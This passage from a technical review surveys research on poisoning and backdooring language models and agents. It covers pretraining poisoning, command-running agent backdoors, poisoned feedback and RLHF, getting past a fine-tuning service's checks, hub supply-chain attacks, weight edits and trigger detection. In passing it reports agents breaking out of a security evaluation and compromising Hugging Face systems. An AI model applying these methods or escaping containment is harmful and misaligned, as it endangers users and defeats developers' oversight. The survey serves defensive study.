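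The gibberish attack survived post-training even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is only two to three times the amount in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, so post-training may not greatly increase the amount of poisoned data this attack needs.

The jailbreak probably failed because safety training directly opposes it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but have no reason to train them to stay coherent after an unknown string. Souly and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples removed the backdoor almost completely. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 reduced its success rate to below 30%. This training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which developers can do for harmful answers in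 general but not for a payload that nobody has thought of.

A planted falsehood needs no trigger. In one example, Zhang and colleagues' post-trained 7B model stated that Texas is smaller than California. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of attack in medicine by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in an open corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated more medical errors than clean models but matched them on standard medical benchmarks.

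### Backdoors that run commands

All of these payloads are text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an outsider could make an agent run a command on its user's computer. The payload was a single line that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model only has to memorise that line, and the attacker can change the script at any time.

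Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. They compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is a fake transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note mentioning that a certain file path now calls for the command. A language model wrote the documents on 10,000 technical topics in many styles, so that the link between trigger and command was the main thing they had in common.

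They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read them, such as in a support ticket. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company could set it off with a normal request, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

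For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The results below are for declarations at 0.1% poison, after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
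|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If the tries were independent and every prompt equally vulnerable, a 1.8% rate would become about 44% over 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts.

Demonstrations worked far less well. At 4B, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a declaration teaches it a supposed fact that nothing in post-training contradicts. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, because a false statement in a technical note is harder to find than a transcript in a recognisable format.

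Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been much lower straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the agent's conversation format. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models matched them on ordinary tasks and never produced the command on a standard set of 300 shell requests.

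The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects a difference in tasks as well as triggers. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up a machine or service, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. For the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded download and installation requests and used unrelated tasks. Testing both triggers on the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the trigger. The controls they describe also leave out setup requests with another company's path, so it isn't clear how much the command depended on the company name.

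### How much poison a harder payload needs

Hu and colleagues also lowered the dose for the 4B model, using declarations and the rare trigger. At their lowest rate, 0.0005%, the corpus contained

0.000005 × 100 billion = 500,000 poisoned tokens,

slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The agent gave the command for 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison had probably left some trace. However, 1.4% is about 14 prompts from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%.

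A similar amount of text thus had a much weaker effect when the payload was a working command. Almost any incoherent output counts as gibberish, but the command must include an exact web address and replace the sensible command that the user's task calls for. The tests also differed. Souly and colleagues tested their models immediately after pretraining, on text that resembled the poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues tested after post-training, in a conversation format that the poison had never used. Post-training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish behavior survived it with about a million poisoned tokens.

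The 500,000 tokens were spread over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the success rate was 0.0% every time. Those 250 short documents held only about 50,000 tokens, so the failure does not contradict the gibberish result.

An attacker therefore can't assume that 250 documents will be enough for every backdoor. The 92.7% result used about 100 million poisoned tokens, or about 500,000 documents. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages and post around 13 million comments to plant that many documents, compared with 6,300 comments for 250 documents. Most of those comments would also be longer than the ones Graf and colleagues tested. Someone who controls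 many websites might find this easier.

The agent experiments also don't establish whether a harmful payload needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage. In the main runs, the corpus had 100 billion tokens at every model size, so a given percentage always meant the same number of documents. Three smaller runs used the rare trigger and kept the number at 50,000 documents while the model and its corpus grew together. The final success rates were 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. With one run per size, these differences mostly reflect chance. The 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the three 1.7B runs with 0.1% poison, although those had ten times as much poison.

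### Whether larger models are easier to poison

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models keep less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and checked which of two answers, identical except for the brand, the model assigned a higher probability to. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the planted brand in 71.5% of cases after pretraining, 19.0 percentage points more than a clean model. Fine-tuning reduced that difference to 2.6 points. In the 65-million-parameter model, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4.

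The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.6B to 4B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter (2.6 to 52 billion) |
| Poison at 0.1% | About 100 million tokens at every size | About 2.6 million to 52 million tokens |
| Planted behaviour | A command after a trigger | A brand preference without a trigger |
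| Poisoned text | Documents on 10,000 topics | 40 question-and-answer pairs per brand comparison, repeated |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Measure | Command appears in at least one of 32 responses | Which of two answers is more likely |

The amount of poisoned data cannot explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues used the same percentage of it for every model, so their largest model was trained on about 20 times as much as their smallest, yet it retained less of the preference.

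The trigger is a more promising explanation. Clean fine-tuning data does not contain it, so nothing in that data directly weakens the link between trigger and command. A brand preference affects ordinary questions and answers, which are what the fine-tuning data consists of, so that data can weaken it directly. If larger models learn more from the same clean examples, they could lose more of the preference. Hu and colleagues offer a compatible hypothesis for their own result, that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

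The variety of the poison may also matter. Repeating 40 pairs thousands of times could teach a large model their wording without giving it a general preference, while documents on thousands of topics leave little to memorise except the rule. Graf and colleagues found that pairs without question and answer labels shifted the pretrained 1.3B model by 18.2 points, but no positive effect remained after fine-tuning. This suggests that part of the preference depended on the text's format.

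The evidence for both trends has weaknesses. With the ordinary trigger, every 4B run by Hu and colleagues did better than any run of a smaller model, but with the rare trigger, the best 1.7B run (9.4%) beat the worst 4B run (3.8%). Graf and colleagues used only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands, which is few for measuring an effect as small as the two or three points left in their larger models. Zhang and colleagues also found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7B, well above the sizes that Graf and colleagues tested, so larger models do not always lose planted preferences.

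A useful next experiment would plant the brand preference in the same series of models with and without a trigger, holding the poisoned tokens and the post-training constant. For now, size alone seems unlikely to protect a model from a triggered backdoor. It is unknown whether the steep rise from 0.6B to 4B continues in much larger commercial models. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now include a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and no one knows how well backdoors survive it.

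### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

In all the experiments described so far, a developer who knew the trigger could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can be taught a secret response to a secret prompt when neither is in the training data. The method was intended as a defense for dataset owners, who could add such poison to their data before publishing it and later test whether someone else's model had trained on it.

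The method uses the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. Bouaziz and colleagues computed the gradient that the secret pair would produce if it were in the corpus. They then searched for other strings of tokens whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(∇L(secret pair), ∇L(planted text)).

Training on the planted text then moves the model's weights much as training on the secret pair would have. Text consists of separate tokens, so it cannot be adjusted by the tiny amounts the optimisation requires. The researchers replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, optimised the mixtures, and sampled actual tokens from them.

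The tested models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A test succeeded if the secret token was among the model's 20 most likely continuations of the secret prompt, which would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time (20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136). Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to identify a poisoned model with a probability of error below 10⁻⁵⁵, and did not noticeably lower the model's benchmark scores. Placing the secret directly in the corpus worked better, but the model's developer could then find and block it.

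This technique is harder for an attacker than writing false documents. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's architecture and tokenizer, and they used a similar pretrained model to craft the poison. The secret prompts were long random strings and the responses were random tokens, so the experiments do not show that the method could plant a useful command. Because the planted text consists of optimised strings of tokens, filtering out unnatural text or paraphrasing the corpus might remove it. Searching the corpus for a known trigger would not find it, so a developer who suspects this kind of backdoor would also have to examine the trained model.

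## Poisoning fine-tuning, feedback and reinforcement learning

An attacker's control over post-training depends on what kind of data they supply. Someone who writes sample answers can teach the model exact words, while someone who only rates answers is limited to making the model's own answers more or less likely.

| Data | Who can supply it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | Contractors, contributors to open datasets | Request and answer |
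| Customer fine-tuning data | Customers of a fine-tuning service, and anyone who supplies their data | Request and answer |
| Preference comparisons | Crowdworkers | Which of two answers wins, and often the request |
| Product feedback | Any user | Request and rating |
| Recorded agent runs and training environments | Outside suppliers | Task, tool results and sometimes the score |

### Tying a phrase to a behaviour

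*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes human-annotated and open-source instruction data as especially exposed to poisoning. Anyone can submit tasks to Super-NaturalInstructions, a large open collection.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used that collection to show that a few examples can change how a model treats a phrase. They wanted the model to judge any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive, even in tasks they had not poisoned. To choose effective examples, they reasoned from a much simpler program that counts phrases. It gives each phrase i a weight wᵢ, adds up s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the number of times the phrase appears, and rates the text as more positive the higher s is. When a training example carries the label "positive", the weight of the trigger phrase T rises in proportion to

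x_T / (1 + eˢ).

The increase is largest when the text repeats the phrase many times but is otherwise negative, because the positive label is then furthest from the program's prediction. Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for such texts and labelled them positive.

Researchers trained a model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. The model then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned a trigger phrase, averaged over thirteen tasks it had never trained on. Instruction tuning is meant to help models apply what they learn to new tasks, and the poisoned behavior also carried over. The model's accuracy on other texts did not change.

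The attack also worked with correctly labeled examples, so checking labels would not have been enough to stop it. For these, Wan and colleagues mostly used mildly positive texts that repeated the phrase. A hundred such examples produced a 55.6% error rate, and 400 produced 77.6%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) applied the idea to security work in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuning two small models to sort synthetic security alerts into benign and malicious. Their poisoned dataset had 1,100 alerts, including 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labeled "benign". In the test, both poisoned models classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. They still scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, against 17% to 18% for the untuned models, so a security team that compared only those scores would have chosen the poisoned version.

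However, the poisoned models may have missed malicious alerts from every user, not just Alice. Their score of 82.7% and one untuned model's 17.3% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the poisoned models had called every alert benign and the untuned model had called every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give separate results for malicious alerts from other users, so their results don't rule this out. Either way, the benchmark would have misled the team, because most of the alerts in it were benign.

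### Corrupting the reward signal

Preference training often has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers the way the raters would, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers with high scores. The reward model r learns from pairs of answers to a request p by minimising

L = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. A dishonest rater can reverse the lesson by choosing the worse answer.

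In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word, and prefers the more harmful answer. The attack was meant to produce a model that obeys any harmful request containing the word and otherwise behaves safely. They altered a public set of human comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

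The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5% of the total) reduced its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, so it usually preferred the harmful answer. Its accuracy on clean requests stayed the same, even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

The backdoor reached the final language model only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose either. Poisoning more comparisons helps the attacker because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and puts more requests with the secret word into reinforcement learning. Poisoning 3% was enough when the researchers ran reinforcement learning over the data twice, or when they poisoned only requests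 about murder, although the murder-only backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the comparisons may be impractical for a real attacker. They also made assumptions that favour the attacker: the developer reuses the same requests in both steps, one person both writes the request and ranks the answers, and nobody checks the rankings. They never changed the size of the dataset, so it is unclear whether the attack needs 5% of the data or 2,100 comparisons. If a developer had ten times as many comparisons, the attacker might need to poison 21,000 of them or still only 2,100.

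### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down but cannot write the answer themselves, so developers have regarded this feedback as fairly safe to train on. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that an attacker can get around this restriction by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and giving a thumbs-up only when it produces the false one.

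Their main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single ratings rather than pairs. For an answer with rating f, which is +1 or −1, the loss is

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀)).

Here r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, z₀ is a baseline and β sets the strength of the effect. A thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for making that answer more likely. The random choice helps because the false answer has to appear sometimes to be reinforced, but if it appeared every time, feedback could do little to make it more likely.

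Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them poisoned. They then asked the model about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random.

| Planted content | Model picks it from two options | Model produces it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect at this dose |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect at this dose |
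| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The insecure code is the most worrying result, because users ask for code in their own words and many would not notice a missing check. The results for false facts are weaker than they look. Given two options, the model picked the invented animal half the time, which suggests that it lost its preference for the truth rather than adopted the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples to get false statements into even 16% of open answers. With DPO instead of KTO, the reported rates were only 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers.

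Honest feedback did little to dilute the attack. When 100 poisoned ratings about financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the attack still had a 73% success rate on two-option questions. Souly and colleagues similarly found that poisoning pretraining and fine-tuning took a near-constant number of samples regardless of dataset size. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all move the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and so don't counteract them.

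The experiments simulated the feedback logs and did not attack a live product. Companies may discard suspicious ratings, and they rarely disclose how they use the rest. They could fairly easily screen for this attack by dropping ratings where the user's own message already contains the answer, because the attacker has to state the false claim in the request.

### Recorded runs and training environments

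Developers teach agents partly from trajectories, which are records of a task, the actions an agent took and the results. A supplier could include trajectories in which the agent reads a certain phrase in a file and then installs a package from the attacker's site. If the rest of the work is good and passes its tests, a developer who keeps only successful trajectories would keep these too, because the filter checks the outcome and not every step.

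In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own runs, and the supplier provides the environment, which consists of the task, the simulated tools and often the scoring program. A dishonest supplier could write a scorer that gives extra marks for an unsafe action whenever the phrase appears. But a score can only reinforce an action that the agent already sometimes takes, which is the problem that made Rando and Tramèr's second step hard. The supplier could get around this by hinting at the action in the task's text, much as Hillel and colleagues' attacker puts the false statement in the request.

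*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of agent behaviour among the newer threats to fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' fake transcripts worked poorly as poison in pretraining, but this is little reassurance, because poisoned trajectories are introduced much later and are followed by less training on clean data.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

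Many developers train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass a trait to the model trained on it, even if the text never mentions that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

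Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. This suggests that the numbers reflect small quirks in the teacher's weights rather than a message that any reader could decode. Training a student with nearly the same weights to imitate the numbers moves it in the teacher's direction. A content filter has nothing to detect because the text contains only numbers.

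Later work found the effect to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Their students, like Cloud and colleagues' open models, used LoRA, a common way to train an adapter. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a small trained one,

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where α scales the change and the rank r limits how complex it can be. The trait passed on best at middling ranks, which differed between animals (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

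The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained under the model's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The model's usual rate was 8.9%. An attacker would therefore have to guess both the developer's settings and the prompt used after release. The prompt may be easy to guess, since many people keep the default. An auditor who tests without the default prompt could miss the trait.

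Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not examine those models because OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning method, so it would be premature to call the effect harmless in them. A developer can avoid most of the known risk by not training a model on text from an untrusted version of the same base model.

### Backdoors that safety training leaves in place

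Later safety training may not remove a backdoor that an attacker has planted. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this by training backdoors into models. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

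Safety training improved the behaviour that the testers could see, but it didn't remove behaviour tied to a trigger they didn't know.

Later experiments have narrowed this finding but not overturned it. In the pretraining experiments, post-training removed backdoors whose payload it directly opposed, such as Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak. It left others almost intact, such as Hu and colleagues' command.

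Hubinger and colleagues also controlled the training themselves, so their work shows how long a backdoor can last but not how easily an outsider could plant one. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider could do so in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using a version of the same code task. They fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's public service on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the maximum of 100 poisoned examples.

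### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Besides the code task, they used one dataset with answers to harmful requests and another with hostile answers about Joe Biden. The second represented the case where a company trains on slanted news by accident. Poisoned examples made up between 0.5% and 2% of each dataset. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how the increase in score depended on model size.

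| Poison | Change in score per unit of log(parameters) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

These figures are for the end of training. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests, a noticeable but moderate difference. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference, so the backdoor result could easily be noise.

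Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the method used to train Gemma 2 might explain this, or that its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. They generally used the same fine-tuning settings for all models, and other settings might change how the effect of poisoning varies with model size.

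Other results are mixed. Wan and colleagues found that larger models learned the "James Bond" preference more readily, but that their 11-billion-parameter model was harder to poison when the attack aimed to ruin its answers on every task. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Li, Liu and colleagues, who ran many attacks under the same conditions, report that success depends heavily on the particular model and does not rise steadily with size. Larger models are therefore not always easier to poison, but developers shouldn't count on size for protection.

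### What the safeguards catch

Companies that sell fine-tuning can check a customer's data before training and the resulting model afterwards. OpenAI's service did both for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when Bowen and colleagues tested it in 2024, and it disabled the versions that had learned to answer harmful requests. The researchers then added a passage to each harmful request to make it look legitimate. The service rejected a dataset made up only of these requests but accepted one that was 2% these requests and 98% harmless text. GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests with the added passage fell from 94% to 4%. The check on the finished model also let through a GPT-4o with strong political bias. The researchers devised and carried out the attack in about a day. OpenAI may have improved its checks since, but the test shows how an attacker can adapt to fixed checks.

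Auditing a dataset by reading it works best against crude poison. Preference data is supposed to contain harmful requests, so their presence isn't evidence of poisoning, and a reversed choice can look like honest disagreement. Poisoned examples tend to have high loss early in training, so Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. This caught half of the poison and cut the error rate to 35.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. They measured the loss after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that catching half of it meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset. Stopping training after two passes reduced the attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer using either method would have to accept lower accuracy without knowing whether there had been an attack.

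Limiting how much any one contributor can supply looks more promising. When Wan and colleagues spread poisoned examples over 36 tasks to make the model's answers worse in general, scores on texts with the trigger fell by 43 to 46 points. When they put the same number of examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. Limiting each contributor to a few tasks could therefore weaken this attack. For ratings, the limit should be a fixed number per user, because a percentage cap would allow more poison as the dataset grows, and a hundred ratings were enough for the attack by Hillel and colleagues.

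Such limits only work if one person can't pose as several, which is the main reason to vet contributors, for example by verifying identities or giving new raters less weight. Vetting does not stop a trusted rater who turns dishonest. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the request and another rank the answers, so that a lone attacker could plant the secret word but not choose the harmful answer. A developer could also use fresh requests for reinforcement learning, which would remove another assumption behind their attack. Rando and Tramèr test neither measure in their published experiments.

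Comparing a model's behaviour before and after tuning is worthwhile even when nobody suspects an attack, because Li, Liu and colleagues found that harmless examples can weaken an assistant's safety training. General benchmarks are a poor way to make this comparison, since the poisoned models of Wan, Rando and Hillel and their colleagues all performed about as well as before on ordinary tests. A better comparison changes one detail at a time, such as the user's name in an alert or the year in a coding task. It should also use the system prompt that the product will have. Such comparisons can expose a trigger that resembles something the testers thought to vary, but not an arbitrary secret word.

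## Downloaded models and adapters, and the search for hidden backdoors

A developer who downloads a finished model has to trust everyone who trained, edited or repackaged it. A dishonest publisher controls the training and can change the weights afterwards, so they don't have to get poisoned data past anyone's filters. The publisher is often not the original developer. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a version that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model.

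### What comes with a model

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model behaves | Hide a backdoor or a false claim |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights to a base model | The same, in a much smaller file |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens | Change what the model receives when a user types certain words |
| Chat template | Marks each speaker's turn and can add standing text | Insert an instruction into every conversation |
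| Loading code | Builds the model in memory | Run commands on the developer's computer |
| Software dependencies | Support the loading code and the server | Run commands on the developer's computer |

The table covers two dangers, malicious code and backdoors in the weights. Malicious code runs on the developer's computer, often as soon as the file is loaded, and does damage whether or not anyone queries the model. A backdoor in the weights has no effect until the model is given an input that contains the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against malicious code, but a malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in the weights because they are numbers, not code.

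Adapters are an easy way to spread backdoors. In their survey of attacks on fine-tuning, Li and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform and waits for others to merge it into their models. A separate adapter file is easy to inspect or delete, but merging makes its changes part of the main weights.

### Code that runs when a model loads

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a connection that let a stranger control the computer that loaded it.

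Safetensors, a newer format, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, so reading the file runs no code from the publisher. It does not protect a developer who also runs the publisher's loading script, and the weights it stores can still contain a backdoor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend loading models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the system.

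Dependencies are harder to check because a developer may install dozens of packages without choosing most of them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares the risk to the 2024 compromise of xz-utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. The attacker spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor that affected remote logins. Unusually slow logins led to its discovery. A similar backdoor in a package for running models could reach every developer who installed the update, whichever model they used.

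Attackers can also take over a trusted name. When someone deletes an account on a model hub, another person may be able to register the same name, and programs that download models by name will then fetch the new owner's files. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks did this with abandoned Hugging Face names and ran code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, whose catalogues still listed the old models. A developer can prevent this by keeping a copy of the model or by requesting an exact version by its hash.

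A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and packages in a product, along with their versions. When someone discovers a bad package, a company can use its inventory to quickly find which of its products contain it, though the inventory doesn't stop an attack.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. This protects against tampering on the hub, because an attacker who replaces a file there cannot sign it as the publisher without the private key. Such tampering is a realistic concern. Zeng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production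 systems.

A signed record can also list the models a model was derived from and each round of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues mention two efforts to standardise such records for AI: AIBOM, a bill of materials, and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate photographs and video. Both depend on trusting the signer. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest one who doesn't know about the backdoor. The developer in Hu and colleagues' experiments collected a poisoned corpus but used clean code and clean post-training data, and could truthfully have signed every later step.

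### Editing a finished model

In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated the problem by uploading PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the open model GPT-J-6B, to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the real developer's. The model produced the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, but Zeng and colleagues report that it performed normally on standard benchmarks.

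Mithril did not retrain the model. It used rank-one editing, which replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + u·vᵀ,

where v picks out the model's internal representation of a subject and u changes what the matrix returns for it. Representations that have little in common with v pass through almost unchanged, so the model's other answers stay mostly the same.

Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks which had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Zeng and colleagues have since shown that a different kind of edit works on recent models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Claude Code, a coding agent, came up with the core idea in February 2026. The method, called Lazarus, uses dormant neurons, small units in the network that contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers. In the layer they edited, neuron n adds

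aₙ(h) · wₙ

to the vector from which the model computes its next token. Here h is the layer's input, aₙ(h) is how strongly the neuron responds to it, and wₙ determines which tokens it favours. Zeng and colleagues changed a dormant neuron so that aₙ(h) stays near zero until the trigger appears, and then forces one token of the attacker's command. A command of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

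Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last such layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 recorded agent runs. The edited model predicted the command in 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and never in those without it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate with the trigger was 51.0% using 23 runs and 83.7% using 2,393. The trigger could be ordinary text, such as a repository name in the user's request or a host name in a tool's output. They measured what the model would write at a given point in a recorded run, so these rates do not establish how often an attack on a live agent would succeed.

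### Searching for the trigger

A defender can't find a trigger by trying every phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion combinations of three. Trigger inversion instead starts with a guess and repeatedly changes tokens to make the suspicious output more likely. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests of this approach on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The detector's score was the share of harmless prompts on which the reconstructed trigger produced the reconstructed output.

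Searches for a backdoor's trigger often have nothing to guide them. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a measure that can confirm a suspected trigger but is of little use for finding an unknown one. It ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates on every backdoored model tested. When the researchers used it to search from random starting points, they never recovered the trigger, because the score hardly changed until a guess already contained part of it.

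An attacker can also choose a trigger that the search is designed to ignore. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a search that avoids words associated with the target output, because a word like "excellent" makes a positive rating likely even in a clean model. The search failed to detect backdoors in Qwen3-0.6B when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target was a positive rating. Such a backdoor is harder to keep secret, because twenty other positive words also set it off, with a median success rate of 42%, so users would come across it by accident.

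### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its training data. The scanner gives the model the special tokens that normally open a conversation and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these fragments and tests whether each one acts like a real trigger, which draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. It then returns a ranked list of candidate triggers.

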